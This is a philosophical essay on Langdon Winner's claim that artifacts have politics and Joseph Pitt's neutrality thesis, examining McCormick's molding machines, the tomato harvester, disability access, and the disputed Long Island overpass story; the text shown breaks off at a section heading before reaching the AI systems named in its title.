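# Do artifacts carry values? Langdon Winner's claim, Joseph Pitt's critique, and what follows for AI systems

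## What it means to say that an artifact has values

Philosophers of technology have long disagreed over whether artifacts can carry moral or political values, or whether values belong only to the people who make and use them. The standard example is a knife, which one person can use to peel an orange for a starving person and another can use to commit murder. It seems natural to praise the first person and condemn the second without judging the knife. Miller opens *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2020) with this example before attacking the view behind it, which philosophers call the neutrality thesis. He attacks the philosopher Joseph Pitt's wording of it: "Technological artifacts do not have, have embedded in them, or contain values."

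In this debate, an artifact is a material or software object that people make to perform a function, such as a knife, an overpass or a spreadsheet. A state bureaucracy or a whole city contains many artifacts but does not count as one. This restriction matters because values are much easier to find in a bureaucracy, which includes people and rules.

The best-known case against neutrality comes from Langdon Winner, an American political theorist. He published his essay in Daedalus (1980) and reprinted it with slightly different wording in his book *The Whale and the Reactor*. In the reprint, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986), Winner argues that people can judge machines and structures for the forms of power and authority they embody, as well as for their efficiency and side effects. He concedes that this sounds wrong at first, because politics seems to belong to people, not things.

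Pitt joined the Virginia Tech faculty in 1971 and became an emeritus professor fifty years later (Virginia Tech, *Joseph Pitt honored with emeritus status*, 2021). He is a pragmatist, and pragmatists hold that a distinction means nothing unless drawing it makes a tangible difference to people's lives. Thompson (2000), discussing Pitt's book *Thinking about Technology*, published that year, describes a theory of knowledge in which people always come to know things in response to a particular problem. In that book Pitt defined technology as "humanity at work" and, according to the review *Organic Necessity*, argued at length that finding out the facts should come before politics and ethics. Another review, *Are We Thinking About Technology?*, reports that he was already criticizing Winner, using *The Whale and the Reactor* as an example of ideology shaping how people understand technology.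 His fullest defense of neutrality was the chapter "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" in Kroes and Verbeek's edited volume *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014).

Pitt's defense of the thesis deserves close attention partly because few others defend it in print. Miller finds that philosophers of technology widely reject it, but that it remains common among the general public and the people who develop technology.

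### Four claims

Someone who says that a knife or a bridge "has values" might mean any of the following:

1. The artifact has effects on people's lives.
2. The artifact is useful for something.
3. The artifact symbolizes something.
4. The artifact is itself open to moral or political judgment, apart from any particular use of it.

Both sides agree that artifacts have effects. Cars pollute the air, though no engineer intended this. Winner thinks it is obvious that industrial production, weapons and communications have changed how people exercise power and what it is like to be a citizen. But he thinks a separate argument is needed to show that the technologies themselves have political properties. Both sides also agree that artifacts are useful. Defenders of neutrality rely on this, because to call something a mere instrument is to say that it is useful for getting something else.

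Symbols are a slightly harder case. A cross in a church stands for a religion, and a flag over a government building stands for a nation. Miller compares both to a five-dollar bill, which is worth five dollars even if some individual refuses to believe it, and concludes that the cross and the flag embed religious and national values. A defender of neutrality can accept these facts but resist the conclusion, since a flag stands for a nation only because enough people agree that it does.

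Philosophers call an artifact value-laden if someone can truly say that it is good or bad, or just or unjust, without knowing who will use it or how. "Value" here includes bad values, so finding a racist value in an object does not mean approving of it. If an object can be bad in itself, an engineer has a reason not to build it that does not depend on predicting what its buyers will do. If only uses can be bad, she has to weigh the likely bad uses against the likely good ones, and Miller argues that this gives her a weaker reason to refuse.

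In their introduction, Kroes and Verbeek set out the traditional view in ethics that only agents and their acts can be morally assessed. On this view, both sides are confused. Calling a gun morally bad is a category mistake, like calling a number heavy, and so is calling it morally neutral, because neutrality is also a moral grade. Pitt's wording avoids the second mistake fairly well. He denies that the gun contains anything to assess, which is different from rating it midway between good and bad.

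### Which sort of value is at stake

The word "value" also needs clarifying. Van de Poel and Kroes (2014) make the most careful attempt, using two distinctions, in *Can technology embody values?*, another chapter of the same volume.

The first is between final and instrumental value. A thing has final value if it is worth having for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is worth having for the sake of something else. The other distinction is between intrinsic and extrinsic value. Intrinsic value depends only on properties that a thing has by itself, while extrinsic value depends partly on how the thing stands to other things or to people. The British philosopher G. E. Moore had run the two together in the early twentieth century, supposing that whatever is valuable for its own sake must be valuable because of its own properties alone. Christine Korsgaard pulled them apart in 1983. Crossing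 them gives four combinations, for which Miller offers these examples:

| | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| **Final** | wisdom | holiness |
| **Instrumental** | education | fashionableness |

People revere a holy object for its own sake, but it is holy only relative to some religion, and followers of another religion may see no value in it.

A rare stamp is another example, and it doesn't depend on theology. Collectors may value the stamp for itself rather than for its usefulness. But rarity is a relation between this stamp and all the others. If someone found a million identical copies in a warehouse, the stamp would lose much of its value even though the stamp itself hadn't changed. Moore's intrinsic value couldn't change this way, because he defined it as value that an exact duplicate would always have, to the same degree and in all circumstances. So it seems that a thing can have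 value for its own sake even when that value depends on its surroundings.

The neutrality thesis does not concern instrumental value, one of the four, since nobody denies that a knife is good for cutting. Van de Poel and Kroes argue that instrumental value is not really value. Their premise is that if something is valuable, people have reasons to respond to it favorably, such as by using, protecting or admiring it. The fact that a knife cuts well gives a person no reason to use it unless he wants to cut something. Following several other philosophers, they add that merely wanting to cut something is not a reason to do it. So being good for cutting does not always bring a reason with it, as real value would. The weak point is the claim about wanting. Pitt describes himself as a follower of Hume in morals, and a Humean is unlikely to grant that claim because Humeans trace reasons back to desires.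 The dispute over neutrality does not depend on this argument, though, because the usefulness of tools was never at issue.

Intrinsic final value can be set aside for the opposite reason, because nobody claims that artifacts have it. Van de Poel and Kroes define a technical artifact as a physical object plus a function, which it has only in relation to what people intend. Without its relational properties, the knife is just a piece of metal with a certain shape, and few people think that metal as such has moral worth. If the thesis denied only that artifacts have intrinsic final value, it would be true but would tell us nothing about technology.

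Miller gives the example of a gun adrift in outer space. He thinks a value can attach to an object only if some system of evaluation ranks certain states of affairs above others and there is some context in which the object might be used. The drifting gun has neither, so it is neutral. If aliens whom it cannot harm found it, it would still lack the values it arguably has among humans. Those values may still have belonged to the gun rather than to the humans, since a stamp also loses its value without other stamps and collectors, even though it was the stamp that was valuable. The two sides disagree about whether, once the gun is back among people it can kill, the badness lies partly in the gun or wholly in what they do with it.

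Extrinsic final value is therefore the only candidate left. The rare stamp still cannot refute Pitt, because nobody designed rarity into it. The same is true of another of van de Poel and Kroes's examples, the guillotine that killed Louis XVI. It may have final value as a piece of history, but nobody designed the king's death into it. Miller reports that they exclude rarity because it is not a physical property, but they exclude it because it is not a *designed* property. Their test seems better, since a function is not purely physical either. The remaining question is whether the features that designers put into a thing can make it morally good or bad for its own sake, among the people it was made for. Van de Poel and Kroes think so, and call the result embodied value.

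The neutrality thesis covers all artifacts, so a single clear exception would refute it, and its opponents can agree that the kitchen knife is neutral. But such an exception would not show that artifacts in general carry values.

### Kinds and specimens

"Artifact" can refer to a kind of technology, such as overpasses, or to a single specimen, such as one overpass on one road. On Miller's reading, Winner allows that the features that give an artifact its values may belong to the kind, which makes the technology as such value-laden, or only to the specimen. For example, if a planner builds an overpass too low for buses, people may object to that overpass without objecting to overpasses in general.

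Winner draws a related distinction between two choices that a community faces. The first is whether to have the thing at all, as with a nuclear reactor, a pesticide or a supersonic airliner. The second arises once the community has said yes, and concerns particular features, such as the route of a power line, the design of its towers or the modes of access to a computer system. This distinction does not exactly match the one between kind and specimen, because a manufacturer can repeat one decision about a feature in a million copies. But the burden of proof shifts in much the same way. Someone who objects to nuclear power as such has to show that no workable design would escape the objection, which is much harder than supporting an objection to one overpass with facts about that overpass.

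Winner and Pitt both distrust talk of Technology as a single thing. Pitt wants to discuss specific technologies, and Winner prefers the plural for a similar reason. But Winner's "technologies" include large systems as well as single objects, so his claim covers more than Pitt's thesis, which is only about artifacts. If a power station turns out to be authoritarian only because of its guards and staff rules, Pitt can agree without giving up his thesis.

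### Power and motives

Winner defines politics as "arrangements of power and authority in human associations", together with what people do within those arrangements. The definition does not include anyone's intentions. Suppose a town's only bridge has a toll gate. Whoever controls the gate has some power over everyone who needs to cross, whether the builder meant to enrich a lord or only to pay for the bridge.

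Pitt, by contrast, takes a value to be an endorsement of some preferred state of affairs, of a kind that moves a person to act. Winner can therefore agree that no toll gate endorses anything, and Pitt can agree that the gate alters who has power over whom and count this among its effects. Much of the literature confuses having values in Pitt's sense with altering power, and Winner sometimes does too. He writes that some of his own examples encompassed purposes beyond their immediate use, which implies that someone had those purposes.

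Winner and Pitt do disagree about moral judgment. Winner holds that the moral and political language people use to evaluate technology has to cover the design and arrangement of artifacts, and that people who have words only for tools and their uses will miss much of what matters. Pitt holds that the blame always belongs to a person. Winner's view needs a step he usually doesn't spell out, because identifying an arrangement of power does not show whether it is good or bad. Moving from "this gate gives its holder power" to "this gate is unjust" requires a view about who ought to have power over whom.

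Winner argues that we should look at the characteristics of technical objects and ask what they mean for the people who live with them. He offers this as a complement to the social determination of technology, the view that the social or economic system around a machine matters and the machine itself hardly does. He thinks that view is a useful corrective for people who study "the computer and its social impacts" without asking who ordered the computer. But taken literally, it implies that technical things make no difference. Once a researcher has found the power holders behind an invention, nothing is left to explain, and studying a machine is no different from studying a tax. At the other extreme is technological determinism, which Winner calls naive. It holds that technology develops by its own internal logic and then, with nothing else intervening, molds society to fit.

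The neutrality thesis and social determination are easy to confuse because both direct attention away from the object and toward people. But someone can accept social determination and reject neutrality, by holding that social forces thoroughly shape a machine and that the machine therefore reflects them. Winner says almost exactly this about one of his examples. He thinks that artifacts can have political properties in two ways. Some technologies require, or at least strongly favor, a particular kind of political relationship. In other cases, the design or arrangement of a device settles a dispute within a community. He considers these cases more straightforward.

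## Winner's first claim: a design can settle a political question

Winner's argument that the design of a device can settle a political dispute has three steps:

1. People can design and build a device so that it has certain consequences before anyone puts it to its professed use.
2. Some of those consequences give some people more power, authority or privilege than others.
3. Someone who judges only the uses of the device will therefore miss part of what matters about it politically.

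Winner claims that a design can have consequences that come before its professed uses, logically as well as in time. For example, the steps at a courthouse entrance are meant to get people up to the door, but they keep a man in a wheelchair outside whether the judge inside is fair or corrupt, and even on a day when nobody climbs them. Nobody has to use the steps badly for him to be shut out, though people usually judge a tool by whether someone used it well or badly. Winner contrasts such cases with the use of television to sell a political candidate, where the power comes from what someone does with the device.

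None of the three steps includes a motive. Winner starts with deliberate schemes because he thinks they show the point most clearly. He admits that they look almost conspiratorial, and Pitt later criticized him for this. His other cases involve less and less intention.

### McCormick's molding machines

Winner gives some of the deliberate cases only a sentence or two, such as the broad Paris streets that Louis Napoleon had Baron Haussmann lay out to prevent a repeat of the street fighting of 1848. He says more about the low overpasses on Long Island and Cyrus McCormick's reaper factory in Chicago.

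Skilled molders made the sand molds for the factory's iron castings. In the mid-1880s the company installed new, largely untested pneumatic molding machines at an estimated cost of $500,000. Winner, relying on the historian Robert Ozanne, reports that unskilled laborers ran the machines, and that the castings were worse and cost more than before. The company gave up the machines after three years. Cyrus McCormick II was fighting the National Union of Iron Molders during this period and wanted to "weed out the bad element among the men." In Winner's account, by the time the company dropped the machines, they had served their purpose of destroying the union.

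Later historical work supports Winner's account of the motive but complicates his account of how the episode ended. Spectre's *What Happened at Harvester?* (2026) draws on *The Long Deep Grudge*, Toni Gilpin's history of labor at the company. After McCormick cut wages by 10 percent, the molders went on strike in March 1885. He brought in strikebreakers, but on April 8 the molders persuaded their 1,200 fellow workers to join them, and he had to restore the old wages. By the end of that summer, he had switched the foundry to the new machines and fired the molders.

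But the workers kept organizing. In February 1886 a committee asked McCormick for a large raise and for the dismissal of five nonunion molders. He agreed to the raise but refused the dismissals. When the workers rejected this, he locked them out, and two weeks later reopened the plant under police protection with men willing to cross the picket line. On May 3 the police attacked strikers at the plant and killed at least one. The next day someone threw a bomb at the police in Haymarket Square, and the strike failed during the crackdown that followed. Worker organizing at the company remained weak for decades.

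So the machines let McCormick get rid of the molders, but defeating the workforce took a lockout, the police and the aftermath of the Haymarket bombing. Winner does say that the story can't be understood without the police repression and the bombing. He could also reply that he meant only the molders' union. But the demand about the five nonunion molders suggests that union control of molding jobs was still in dispute months after the machines arrived.

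The poor castings and the early scrapping are also weaker evidence of a motive than Winner suggests, because people who buy untested machinery often misjudge it. An owner who installed the machines in 1885 could easily have expected savings and been disappointed. Kennedy (1911), in *Banishing Skill from the Foundry*, wrote that economic forces were making molding machines ever more profitable, despite the molders' resistance. Stecker (1918), in *The Founders, the Molders, and the Molding Machine*, found that foundry owners had gone on to introduce unskilled labor successfully. But Harris (2000), in *The Rocky Road to Mass Production*, describes the effects of mechanization on the industry from 1890 to 1940 as slow and limited. The better evidence against McCormick is his own remark about the bad element and his purchase of the machines within months of losing a strike.

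Kennedy and Stecker both report that the Molders' Union later changed its membership rules to let in the people who ran the machines. The machines threatened the union in 1885 because it was a craft union, and its strength came from a skill the company couldn't easily replace. A union that already admitted common laborers would have had less to fear from the same equipment. So the machines' effect on power depended partly on the union's rules, which no one could have learned by inspecting the machines alone.

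### The tomato harvester

Researchers at the University of California began developing a mechanical tomato harvester in the late 1940s. Without the machine, crews of farm workers went through a field three or four times, picking only the ripe tomatoes each time. The harvester goes through once, cutting the plants off at the ground and shaking the fruit loose. Later models also sort the tomatoes electronically. Ordinary tomatoes were too delicate for the machine, so agricultural researchers bred tougher ones that didn't taste as good.

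According to the studies Winner cites, the mechanical tomato harvester saved about five to seven dollars a ton over hand picking, but each machine cost more than $50,000. If those savings leave out the purchase price, a grower would have had to harvest roughly 7,000 to 10,000 tons before a machine paid for itself, which is much easier on a large farm. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, although total production rose substantially. By the late 1970s, mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs in the tomato industry.

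The figures for growers are weaker evidence of the harvester's effect than the figure for jobs. They compare the number of growers before and after the machine spread, so they can't separate its effect from that of anything else that changed in California farming over those years. The machine's price is still a good reason to think it contributed.

Winner knows of nobody who claimed that this was a plot. William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, cleared the original developers of wanting to concentrate the industry. But Winner argues that the small growers weren't just unlucky, because research at American agricultural colleges had favored large agribusiness for decades. That research regularly produced results that some groups saw as breakthroughs and others as crushing setbacks. He compares this to a deck stacked in favor of some players, though nobody set out to hurt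 the others. He concludes that the harvester not only symbolizes an unequal social order but embodies it.

This conclusion needs an extra step. The bias Winner describes belongs first to a system of research, which includes people and budgets and is not an artifact. California Rural Legal Assistance, representing farm workers and others, sued over that system, charging that the university spent tax money on projects that helped a few private interests at the expense of farm workers, small farmers and consumers. The university denied the charges, saying that accepting them would mean giving up all research with any possible practical application. A defender of neutrality could have backed either side without saying anything about the machine's politics.

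Winner has to show that the research system's bias shaped the features of the machine itself. The harvester's size and price are fairly good evidence of this, since a small, cheap one would probably have favored large farms less. But he overstates the point when he writes that the machine is compatible only with highly concentrated tomato growing. Small growers might have shared a harvester or hired one by the day. Later in the same essay he describes all the technologies in this first group as relatively flexible in design and variable in their effects, which is hard to reconcile with "only".

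### Designs that shut people out through neglect

During the 1970s, disabled people in the United States organized to draw attention to how ordinary objects, such as buses, buildings, sidewalks and plumbing fixtures, kept many of them from moving about freely. Winner thinks the cause was mostly long-standing neglect, and that hardly anyone actively intended to keep disabled people out of public life. He says that once the movement had made the problem visible, it was evident that justice required a remedy, and people redesigned and rebuilt many kinds of objects.

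The exclusion of disabled people is the least dramatic of Winner's cases, and he gives it only a paragraph, but it supports his first claim better than the other two do. Without McCormick's motive, the molding machines are just a bad investment that put some skilled men out of work. The exclusion of disabled people doesn't depend on anyone's motive, so evidence that every architect meant well would not weaken the case. It doesn't depend much on how people use the objects, either. A bus with high steps keeps a wheelchair user off even if the driver is courteous and the route is well planned.

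One could object that neglect is still something people do. The bus designers presumably pictured a passenger who could climb steps, and they could have pictured someone else. That is true, and it may mean the designers were at fault, but people could see that the buses were unfair to disabled passengers without first deciding whether the designers should have known better.

### Designs compared with laws

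Winner distinguishes the choice of whether to have a thing at all from the choice of which features to give it, and the harvester's history includes both. Developing and adopting a mechanical harvester was the first kind of choice. Adding electronic sorters to it later was the second, and Winner says this again changed the machine's effects on wealth and power in California agriculture.

Winner takes another example of the second kind from the historian David Noble, who compared two ways of automating machine tools. In record/playback, a machinist makes a part by hand while the equipment records the motions so it can repeat them. In numerical control, someone writes the motions as a program, which can be done in an office far from the shop floor. The two systems have similar electronic and mechanical components, but the first relies on the machinist's skill, while the second makes it easier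 for managers to take control of the work. A company that looked only at cost and efficiency could choose between them without noticing that it was also deciding how much control managers would have over the work.

Because of cases like these, Winner compares technological innovations to legislative acts and to the founding of a political order. Each sets up a framework that people will live within for generations, and the people involved in the decision have unequal power and unequal awareness of what is at stake. He concludes that the details of a new machine or highway deserve the same careful attention as the rules and roles of politics.

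The comparison between designs and laws is imperfect. A legislature that passes a law issues a command and claims a right to be obeyed, while someone who builds a flight of steps or a tomato harvester does neither. People can also disobey a law, challenge it in court or vote out the legislators who passed it, but they can't disobey a flight of steps. Winner could still use these differences to support his conclusion. If a design can settle who takes part in public life without a vote, and without most people noticing, there is more reason to examine it in advance.

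In the preface to the second edition of *The whale and the reactor*, Winner (2020) takes the comparison further and suggests seeing material artifacts as "constitutional phenomena." He means that devices, institutions, ideals and civic habits are interconnected and together express the quality of life in a society. This may be a good way to study technology, but it is less useful against the neutrality thesis. If the politics belongs to the whole combination, Pitt can say that it comes from the parts that involve people.

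The comparison with laws also explains why Winner cares about timing. He thinks people have by far the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology. As they build the equipment, invest money in it and form habits around it, the original flexibility "vanishes for all practical purposes." The harvester fits this pattern. By the time Californians could see its full effects, breeders had changed the tomato, growers had paid for the machines, and most of the growers who might have wanted something different had left the business.

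His other two cases fit less well. McCormick got rid of his machines after three years, so something else kept the workers weak for decades afterward. Once disabled people had organized, others rebuilt many of the things that had shut them out. A more accurate claim is that changing a design usually gets more expensive over time, and that somebody then has to push for the change.

### Is the design political, or only the decision to use it?

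Even if every one of these designs shifted power from some people to others, it wouldn't follow that the designs are political. A late frost that ruins small farms while large ones survive also shifts power, but nobody thinks the frost is political. Winner needs to explain how the harvester differs from the frost.

Winner's examples suggest that the harvester differs from a frost because people choose how to make and arrange it. They could have chosen differently, with different results for who held power. When people choose one version over another, they are also choosing among those results, whether or not they realize it.

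A defender of neutrality can accept all of this and say that people's decisions about the machines were political, not the machines themselves. McCormick decided to install the molding machines, the university decided to fund the harvester, and growers decided to buy it. On this view, the machines changed who had power only because people with power deployed them, and anyone who objects to the results should object to those people's decisions.

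This reply works very well against the McCormick case. Neither Winner nor Spectre describes McCormick as having designed the machines. He bought equipment that unskilled men could operate to get rid of skilled ones. Another owner could have bought the same equipment just to save money. Any purpose the machines had beyond making castings seems to have been McCormick's. So the case with the clearest political intention gives little support to the claim that the *design* was political.

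The reply works less well for the harvester, because nobody decided that California should have 600 tomato growers instead of 4,000. Each grower decided only whether to buy a machine. The defender can say that the outcome was the sum of many separate decisions, but then has to explain why they added up to this result. Part of the explanation is that the machine was large and expensive.

Winner's best answer is to keep the decision to deploy the same and change only the design. He doesn't put it quite this way, but his examples allow it. Suppose a city runs buses along a street so that people there can get to work. Some disabled residents can ride if the buses have ramps but have to stay at home if the buses have high steps. The city's motive and the route are the same either way, so the decision to run buses can't explain why only one design excludes these residents. In Noble's comparison,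 too, a company could automate its machine tools for the same reason under either system and end up with a different balance of power on the shop floor.

Winner's 2020 preface gives an older example. In the fifth century BCE, Athens built long walls connecting the city to its port, and Sparta demanded that Athens take them down. The Spartans objected partly to what the walls symbolized, which was that Athens was ready to act alone. But they also feared that the walls would shift the balance of power in any war. An Athenian promise to use the walls responsibly would not have answered this worry, because the walls would protect Athens just by standing there.

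Winner can make this claim and still accept that people shape technology. Bijker (2007), in *Dikes and Dams, Thick with Politics*, argues that people and technology shape each other. He attributes the contrast between Dutch and American coastal engineering to differences in the two countries' technological cultures, especially in how each handles risk. He also argues that water technologies have political effects of their own, for instance on social stratification in Indian villages.

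The defender can also reply that choosing steps over ramps was itself a decision. Somebody specified the steps, and somebody at the city approved the order, so the politics still lies in what people decided, even if they decided it earlier than one might have thought. This seems right, but it grants Winner most of what he wanted. He was arguing against people who look only at how others use a finished product, and the defender now agrees that those people should examine the design before anyone uses it.

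They still disagree about whether the bus itself is unjust or only the people who ordered it. The bus with steps comes close to being value-laden, because someone who knows that disabled people live in the city can call it unjust without knowing who will drive it or where. The defender can answer that "this bus is unjust" is only shorthand for saying the city ought to replace it.

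## The Long Island overpasses: what the historical record shows

Winner's most famous example is a set of about two hundred low overpasses above the parkways of Long Island, east of New York City. Some leave as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb. In his account, Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, chose this height to keep buses, which were twelve feet tall, off the parkways. Poor people and Black people, who mostly depended on public transit, therefore had a harder time reaching Jones Beach, a large public park that Moses opened in 1929.

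Winner took this story from *The Power Broker* (1974), Robert Caro's biography of Moses, and Caro relied on two people. One was Sidney Shapiro, a close associate of Moses and former chief engineer of the Long Island State Park Commission. According to Caro, Moses told Shapiro to build the bridges too low for buses. In the passage that NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* quotes, Caro wrote that buses had to take local roads, which made the trip to the beach discouragingly long. He did not claim that this made the beach impossible to reach. He added that buses needed permits to enter state parks, and that Black groups found these very hard to get.

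In an interview that the blogger mitchw (2022) quotes, Caro recalled Shapiro saying that Moses's side had also secured a law banning buses from the parkways, but that laws can change and "it's very hard to tear down a bridge once it's up."

Caro's other witness was Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who noticed that the bridge ahead of him looked low. He measured the next one with a yardstick, found that it was eleven feet high at the curb, and concluded at once that Moses had meant to keep buses out. Because Koppelman only inferred the motive, the direct evidence of what Moses intended is Shapiro's memory, which Caro recorded decades after the first bridges went up. The German sociologist Bernward Joerges looked for an earlier source and found none.

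### The ban, the other roads and the timetable

Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, pointed out that parkways across the United States excluded trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles, a rule that dated back to nineteenth-century carriage drives. He found one exception, the parkway from Washington to Mount Vernon, which admitted buses only after a long argument. American engineers told him that low bridges made sense because higher ones would have cost much more and tall vehicles were barred from the roads anyway. Joerges also saw an aesthetic purpose, since Moses took care to fit each bridge to its landscape.

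The ban seriously weakens Winner's version of the story, because it explains both why buses stayed off the parkways and why nobody needed to build high bridges over them. It weakens Caro's version less, because his witness, Shapiro, mentioned the ban and said the low bridges would keep buses out if it were repealed. But Shapiro seems to have credited Moses with a rule that already existed nearby. City Journal reports that in Westchester County, north of the city, the Bronx River Parkway was open only to cars by 1924, three years before the first section of Moses's Southern State Parkway opened. Moses may have wanted buses banned for a bad reason, but his parkways would probably have had a ban anyway.

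Joerges's other main objection is that people could reach the Long Island beaches without using the parkways. A railroad had run from the city since 1877, and ordinary roads ran alongside and across the parkways. This refutes many retellings, but Caro himself had said that buses could use local roads. The railroad also partly counts against Joerges's argument, because Moses vetoed a branch line that would have taken trains to Jones Beach itself.

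Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, replied to Joerges in the same issue of the journal and printed a bus timetable at the end. Berry (2015) recalled on a mailing list for historians of computing that Woolgar and Cooper had discussed publishing the timetable alone, as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published." The timetable shows that buses ran to the beach when it was printed, but not how easily a family without a car could have made the trip in the 1930s. It is also compatible with Caro's claim about slow local roads. On the same mailing list, Thomas Haigh guessed that Caro was right about the early years and that buses later got lower.

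Woolgar and Cooper didn't think the timetable settled the matter either. Joerges (1999), in *Scams Cannot be Busted*, quotes them warning against the idea that anyone had established Moses's true intentions. They called the story an urban legend, which people will keep retelling and reshaping no matter what the documents show. Joerges preferred to call it a parable, because urban legends have no known author and this story does. In his view, it spread because it combined a concrete event, a simple theory of cause and effect, and an urgent moral, and was loose enough for each author to adapt. In one German retelling, the parkways had become the only way to the beaches and Winner had discovered the bridges himself.

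Joerges expected scholars to cite the story less often. But in 2021 the US transportation secretary, Pete Buttigieg, told a version of it at a press conference, which fits Woolgar and Cooper's prediction better.

### Measurements and letters

The bridges can be measured even if nobody can recover what Moses was thinking. In 2017 Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, published a comparison of their clearances. *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (Brasuell, 2021) reports that he compared the 20 original bridges, viaducts and overpasses on the Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period. Eastbound, according to NYC Urbanism, the Southern State clearances averaged 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, and four bridges were under eight feet. Campanella noted that Moses had copied his bridges from the Westchester parkways, where they were also low,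 but he found the ones on the Southern State substantially lower.

This difference in height is the best evidence in Shapiro's favor. If all parkways had equally low bridges, his story would have nothing to explain. But if the Westchester bridges were already too low for a twelve-foot bus, building the Long Island bridges even lower kept out no more buses, and the difference may have come from cost or taste. The measurements also can't show who chose the heights.

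City Journal has since used letters from 1946 to argue, against Caro, that Moses just disliked big vehicles on his parkways. When a city official asked whether a bus operator could take airport passengers along the Belt Parkway in Brooklyn and Queens, Moses was furious that the operator had tried again. His staff also turned back Army and Navy trucks, and an Army colonel apologized. The letters show that he enforced the ban against people he had no obvious reason to look down on, since few poor people flew in 1946. But he wrote them about two decades after the first Long Island bridges were built, and they concern who could use the roads, not how high to build the bridges. He could also have had more than one reason for the ban.

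### Prejudice, intention and effect

Moses could have been prejudiced without building his prejudice into the bridges, and he could have tried to build it in without succeeding.

It is well established that Moses looked down on many of the people he built for. According to Shapiro, Frances Perkins, who knew Moses, said that he thought of the common people as "lousy, dirty people" who threw bottles all over Jones Beach. This account is secondhand, but people who doubt the bridge story concede much the same. Joerges calls Moses a "structural racist", meaning that Moses's supposedly progressive policies left race and class relations as they were, but says that he never pursued an explicitly racist scheme. Barkan, a commentator who defends Moses's legacy as complex, allows that he may have been an elitist who said nasty things about people unlike himself.

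Some of Caro's evidence about race is disputed. Caro wrote that Moses left one swimming pool in Harlem unheated while heating the others. According to an opinion piece from the Manhattan Institute, this pool served a mostly Italian neighborhood and all the pools had heat. Kenneth Jackson, a historian at Columbia University, told Joerges that he had sent generations of students to check episodes in the biography, and that many of those episodes looked doubtful or slanted.

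Nobody disputes that Moses wanted buses off his parkways, and he probably wanted the bridges to help keep them off. Shapiro was in a position to know, he had no obvious reason to invent a story that discredited his old boss, and Campanella's measurements fit his account. There is much less evidence that Moses did this *because* the passengers were poor or Black. His veto of the railroad branch fits that motive, but it also fits his wish to protect Long Island from the development that railroads brought. Barkan asks where the documents are, given how much paper Moses left behind. Their absence is only weak evidence against the motive, because Moses could have given such an order aloud. The racial motive may well be real, but Winner presents it as fact when the evidence for it is almost entirely one man's word.

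The claim about effect has the least support. While the ban was in force, the police could turn a bus away from a parkway however high its bridges were. A City of New York guide (2017) still listed the Long Island parkways, like those in Westchester, as closed to commercial vehicles. The bridges would have made a large difference only if somebody had tried to lift the ban. Perhaps nobody tried because the bridges made trying pointless, which is what Shapiro said Moses was counting on, but this is speculation.

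Joerges reports that Jones Beach stayed mostly white although Black visitors could reach it by other routes, and he thinks they had many reasons to go elsewhere. His evidence includes impressions from correspondents and a 1951 report in which Moses blamed an 80-cent fare for pushing low-income families to overcrowded Coney Island. If Caro is right about the permits, they were a more precise tool than the bridges, because an official can refuse a permit to a Black group and grant one to a white group, while a low bridge stops both groups' buses. No good evidence supports the popular version, in which the bridges alone kept Black New Yorkers off the beach.

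*Robert Moses Bridge Story Debunked*, published by Outside the Beltway, reports that the historian Peter Shulman calls the story largely debunked. That seems about right for the overpasses' effect but too strong for Moses's intention.

### What Winner's argument loses if the story is false

Winner told Joerges in an interview, "My point is not explanatory, it is about political choices." But his advice about political choices depends on an explanation, because people have less reason to search designs for hidden purposes if designs rarely do what their designers want.

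Joerges calls the overpasses the only immediately plausible case Winner offers of someone designing a thing for a political purpose and achieving it, which seems close to the truth. McCormick had a political purpose, but nobody describes him as designing his molding machines. The high steps on buses excluded people, but unintentionally. Haussmann's boulevards might qualify, but Winner barely discusses them. Without the overpasses, he has no well-developed example of successful discrimination by design. He can still make his more general claim that a design can settle who has power or access, because that claim doesn't depend on the designer's motive.

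In the mailing-list discussion that Berry joined, James Sumner suspected that many people who learn the principle from the bridges then notice so many other examples that disproving the original would not change their minds. That is reasonable if the other examples have better evidence behind them, but it would be less so if people had simply learned from the bridge story to see a purpose in every awkward object.

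Some philosophers avoid the historical dispute by treating the case as a thought experiment. Miller, for instance, assumes for the sake of argument that the story is true. This is a fair way to argue against Pitt, because his thesis seems to be about what artifacts *can* contain, so even a hypothetical exception would refute it. An imagined case can also be clearer than the real one, with no ban on buses, no alternative routes and a signed order from Moses.

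It also lets a philosopher change one thing at a time. Suppose two planners build identical nine-foot overpasses, too low for any bus, on identical roads. One wants to keep Black bus riders away, and the other likes low stone arches. Someone who calls only the first bridge racist has to accept that the racism isn't in its physical features alone, because the second bridge has the same ones. Someone who calls both unjust because of whom they keep out has made the planner's motive irrelevant to that judgment, so what Moses said to Shapiro hardly matters. Pitt, who asks where on the blueprint anyone can see the value, would say that neither bridge contains one. The thought experiment makes these options clear but doesn't show which is correct.

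It also cannot show how often designers attempt this sort of thing, or how often it works. Joerges thinks it seldom works, arguing that a structure gets its power from rules about who may use it and only rarely from its form. The parkway ban supports him, since it would exclude even a bus small enough to fit under the bridges. But form matters more than he allows. NYC Urbanism mentions a bus full of high school students that hit a low bridge on the Southern State, and a permit would not have let that bus fit under the bridge.

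Miller also concludes from the case that values in technology are effective because people seldom notice them. Miller argues that keeping Black visitors out by political means would probably have met opposition, which the bridges avoided. But an assumed story can't support a claim about what works, and the record gives some reason to doubt Miller's claim. New York newspapers reported with approval that the parkways would be free of commercial traffic. In 1929, according to City Journal, labor unions and social-justice advocates welcomed a regional plan that praised car-only parkways. An openly racial ban might well have met more resistance, but the rule that kept buses off the parkways was public from the start.

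## Winner's second claim: some technologies require or favor a form of authority

Someone could have designed the overpasses, the molding machines and the tomato harvester differently, for example by raising the bridges or making the harvester cheaper. Winner's second claim is about technologies that he thinks bring a particular pattern of power to any community that adopts them, whatever the details of the design and whoever governs. He calls these "inherently political technologies." If any exist, a community's only real choice is whether to adopt them.

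This claim depends on whether a technology really needs the arrangement of power that people say it needs, not on anyone's motives, including those of Moses and McCormick.

### Four forms of the claim

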